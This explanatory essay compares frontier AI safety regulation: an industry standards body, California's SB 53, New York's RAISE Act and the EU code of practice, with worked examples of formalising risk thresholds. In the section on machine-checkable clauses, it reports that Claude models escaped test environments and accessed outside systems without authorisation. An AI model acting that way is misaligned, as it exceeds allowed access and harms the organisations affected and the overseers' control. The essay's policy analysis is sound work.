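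Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally wanted a body with federal oversight. In July the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A draft executive order then stalled, which 李 (2026) attributes to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. 李 also reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).

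The model for the new body is FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. Without similar supervision, the AI body would be a private organisation writing rules, like FINRA, but without the public check on them.

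The body's first decision, and possibly one of its most important, would be to define which models are "frontier" and so need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of openly available models would probably fall outside the first round. Some people in the industry fear that the standards will become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing them.

Joint drafting also carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) warns that competitors meeting to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement to slow down is the safety standard most likely to look like a cartel. Companies would face less antitrust risk if a statute required the same limit.

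### California's SB 53: developers must follow their own promises

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its main duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters. In the framework, each company explains how it identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

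The legislature wrote part of the specification itself. It defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Each developer then sets its own thresholds for when a model is capable enough to pose such a risk, and decides what to do when a model reaches them.

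No authority approves the framework, whereas a carmaker's safety case has to satisfy an approval authority before the vehicle goes on sale. California's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a framework, misleads the public about it or doesn't follow it. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue at which the main duties begin.

When the law holds developers to their own safety limits, a cautious developer takes on more legal risk than a lenient one. In an invented example, developer A promises not to release any model that completes more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, while developer B sets its limit at 60%. Each then builds a model that completes 40%. If both release their models, only A breaks the law, though the models are equally dangerous.

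A could also raise its limit to 50% before the release. SB 53 allows this if A publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Some frameworks have included such flexibility. OpenAI's April 2025 version, for example, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A developer that uses such a clause is still following its framework.

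California nearly had a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He signed SB 53 a year later, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under SB 53, a court mostly compares a company's conduct with the company's own text, whereas under SB 1047 a court would have decided what the vague term "unreasonable" meant.

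The California Legislature's analysis lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The industry therefore did not write the law alone. The sponsors' main achievement was to make companies' private promises public and enforceable. Outsiders can read the frameworks for free and see when a company weakens one, though developers may remove passages to protect trade secrets or security.

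### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, because she thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they brought the act close to SB 53.

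New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, requires large developers to implement, publish and follow their frameworks. They must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but private individuals can't sue under the Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

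The main difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and can make rules. The Act doesn't appear to require the office to approve a framework before a developer releases a model. Still, the office might use its rules to make frameworks easier to compare, for instance by requiring every developer to report results from the same tests. It is less clear whether the office could also set a maximum score, and a developer would probably challenge such a rule in court.

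Illinois has instead chosen annual independent audits of compliance, starting in 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. If the auditors only check whether each company follows its own framework, they will find violations but miss weaknesses in the framework itself.

### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

Both state laws stand as of early December 2026, despite several federal attempts to remove laws like them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* argues that the vote is weak evidence of support for rules on extreme risks, because many opponents of the moratorium were mainly worried about child safety.

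Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the agencies would have to persuade a court. The White House also proposed a national framework that would pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. Congress had not enacted it by July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), and Tam's November survey describes the federal proposals as still pending.

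The November elections probably made Congress less likely to pre-empt the state laws without setting federal safety rules. Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Congress might still pre-empt the state laws as part of a bargain that includes federal safety rules. Trump could veto strict rules, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

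### The EU code of practice: experts draft and the Commission assesses

JTC 21's standards on high-risk systems don't cover general-purpose models, so the EU's AI Act relies on a code of practice for those models until suitable standards exist.

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting. Around 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, could comment on three drafts. Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts, which critics saw as privileged access. The process began at the end of September 2024, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Nine months is longer than a company takes to edit its own framework, but much shorter than the process at JTC 21, which started work in 2021 and had its first AI Act standard cited in 2026.

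The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last of these applies only to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. It gains legal effect in stages:

1. The AI Act imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not it signs the code.
2. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether the code covers those duties. They found it adequate on 1 August 2025.
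3. A provider that signs the code may rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. This is weaker than the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives.
4. A provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.
5. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine providers that breach their duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

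If the experts' code had been late or inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself. Neither the Accord nor SB 53 includes an equivalent power.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list the Commission published in August 2025. Fourteen months later, Meta did sign the White House Accord, which was much less demanding and carried no penalties.

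The experts left part of the specification to the companies. Under the safety chapter, each signatory writes its own framework, sets its own risk levels and decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. The AI Office receives the framework and a report on each model but doesn't approve either in advance. The Commission can investigate and, if necessary, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The public may see less than in California, because signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

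### What a machine would need to check one requirement

Under the code, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers, based on what the model can do, and allow a safety margin. One way to write the requirement as a formula is

s(j) + δ(j) < T(j), for every risk j in J.

J is the list of risks, s(j) is the model's score on a test for risk j, T(j) is the score at which the risk becomes unacceptable, and δ(j) is the safety margin. The experts fixed part of J by requiring every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They let the signatories choose the tests, margins and thresholds.

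Suppose a developer tests for cyberattacks with 50 hacking tasks, and sets T at 20% and δ at 5 percentage points. Its model completes seven tasks, or 14%. Since 14 + 5 = 19, the model passes. But the developer gave the model one attempt at each task. If every attempt has an independent 14% chance of success, five attempts at each task would produce an expected score of

1 − 0.86⁵ = 53%,

and the model would fail badly. A real attacker can try more than five times, so the number of attempts belongs in the specification. So do the tools the model may use and how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities.

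The sample is also small. Seven successes in 50 tasks give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 27%, so the model's true success rate could be above the threshold even with one attempt. The drafters would have to decide whether to use the observed 14% or the upper bound of 27% as the score.

Once somebody has specified all this, a computer can check the inequality instantly, but the result is only a fact about a test. Nobody has the world model needed to prove a limit on actual harm, which would have to cover the attackers, their targets and the targets' defences.

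A clause in the Accord is closer to something a machine could verify. Companies should ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". A verifier can't read intentions, but the company could replace them with a list of permitted systems:

if action a reaches system x, then x is in A.

This is a level 3 specification in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking, a hand-written formula for a limited property. It addresses a real problem. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

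The word "reaches" still needs a definition. Suppose A includes a server where programmers share software. The model uploads a program there, and a hospital downloads and runs it. The model connected only to permitted systems, but its code is running inside the hospital. A drafter could count such indirect access as reaching the hospital, but then the verifier would need a world model of who downloads what. Somebody must also decide who may add systems to A and whether the model can ask for additions. Under the Accord, each company would settle these points alone.

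### Arguments for and against company authorship

Developers know how their models work and which safeguards are practical. The National Law Review also warns that detailed government rules could quickly become obsolete. The US government has been short of experts too. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House adviser who contributed to the administration's AI strategy, reports that in June 2026 officials were holding back new models but could not tell developers what standard would satisfy them. It says officials had also dismissed the head of the government's AI testing centre, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of the appointment.

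This is a good argument against asking that government to write a detailed specification by itself in the near future, but a weaker one for letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable, because knowing how a model behaves doesn't entitle anyone to choose T. A regulator could require companies to supply test results and have outside experts draft the text, much as the EU did. But the EU's experts left the thresholds to the developers, which suggests that outsiders find them hard to set or agree on.

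The other main argument is about speed, and both sides use it. A company can revise its standard in an afternoon. David Robinson, who recently left a senior safety role at OpenAI, told the Los Angeles Times that the time between model generations is now "measured in weeks". He still concluded that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law". When models change that fast, a company under commercial pressure can weaken a safeguard as quickly as improve it.

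The most common objection is that the companies will serve their own interests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, predicts that nobody will trust the six companies if they define safety, choose the measurements and judge the results. Nguyen expects them to concentrate on self-improving AI, dangerous capabilities and control, and to neglect harms such as leaks of personal information. He wants public-interest groups and government laboratories to advise the standards body. If it rejected their advice, they could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer. That would be an improvement, though its value would depend on whether the overseer could change the standards.

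Defenders can point to cases in which companies have acted against their immediate interests. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both companies recently paused the testing or release of models that failed their own safety standards. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. So company standards can have some force even without a law behind them. But the executives who made these decisions also decide whether to repeat them, and a delay hurts a company more when its rivals don't delay too.

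Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws a similar conclusion in an essay published on 30 November and summarised in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios report. He wants Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop the next one. He argues that only a legal mandate can ensure that everyone complies.

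David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford fixed costs that small ones can't. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. A revenue threshold like California's would address most of this objection by exempting the smaller company from the main duties. However, small developers may eventually build dangerous models, and they would be exempt too. The California legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's findings and noted that it might need to pass further laws.

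As Sacks's objection suggests, self-interest can make a standard too strict as well as too lenient. Established companies might prefer a strict rule that they already meet and their competitors don't, so a regulator would need to check for both problems.

Uneven strictness may be easier to reduce than self-interest. Publishing the frameworks helps because journalists and researchers can compare them and ask why one company accepts three times as much risk as another. They can do that only if the frameworks use comparable measures. If two companies test hacking ability with different tasks, limits of 20% and 60% may allow the same level of ability. A common test would therefore be useful even if every developer kept its own threshold.

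The standards companies adopt in January could outlast the voluntary arrangement. The White House task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027, just after the deadline for minimum standards. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares several of the Accord's principles, according to Crowell & Moring. If legislators decide to make the four layers compulsory, they will already have six working texts, all written by the companies that would have to follow them.
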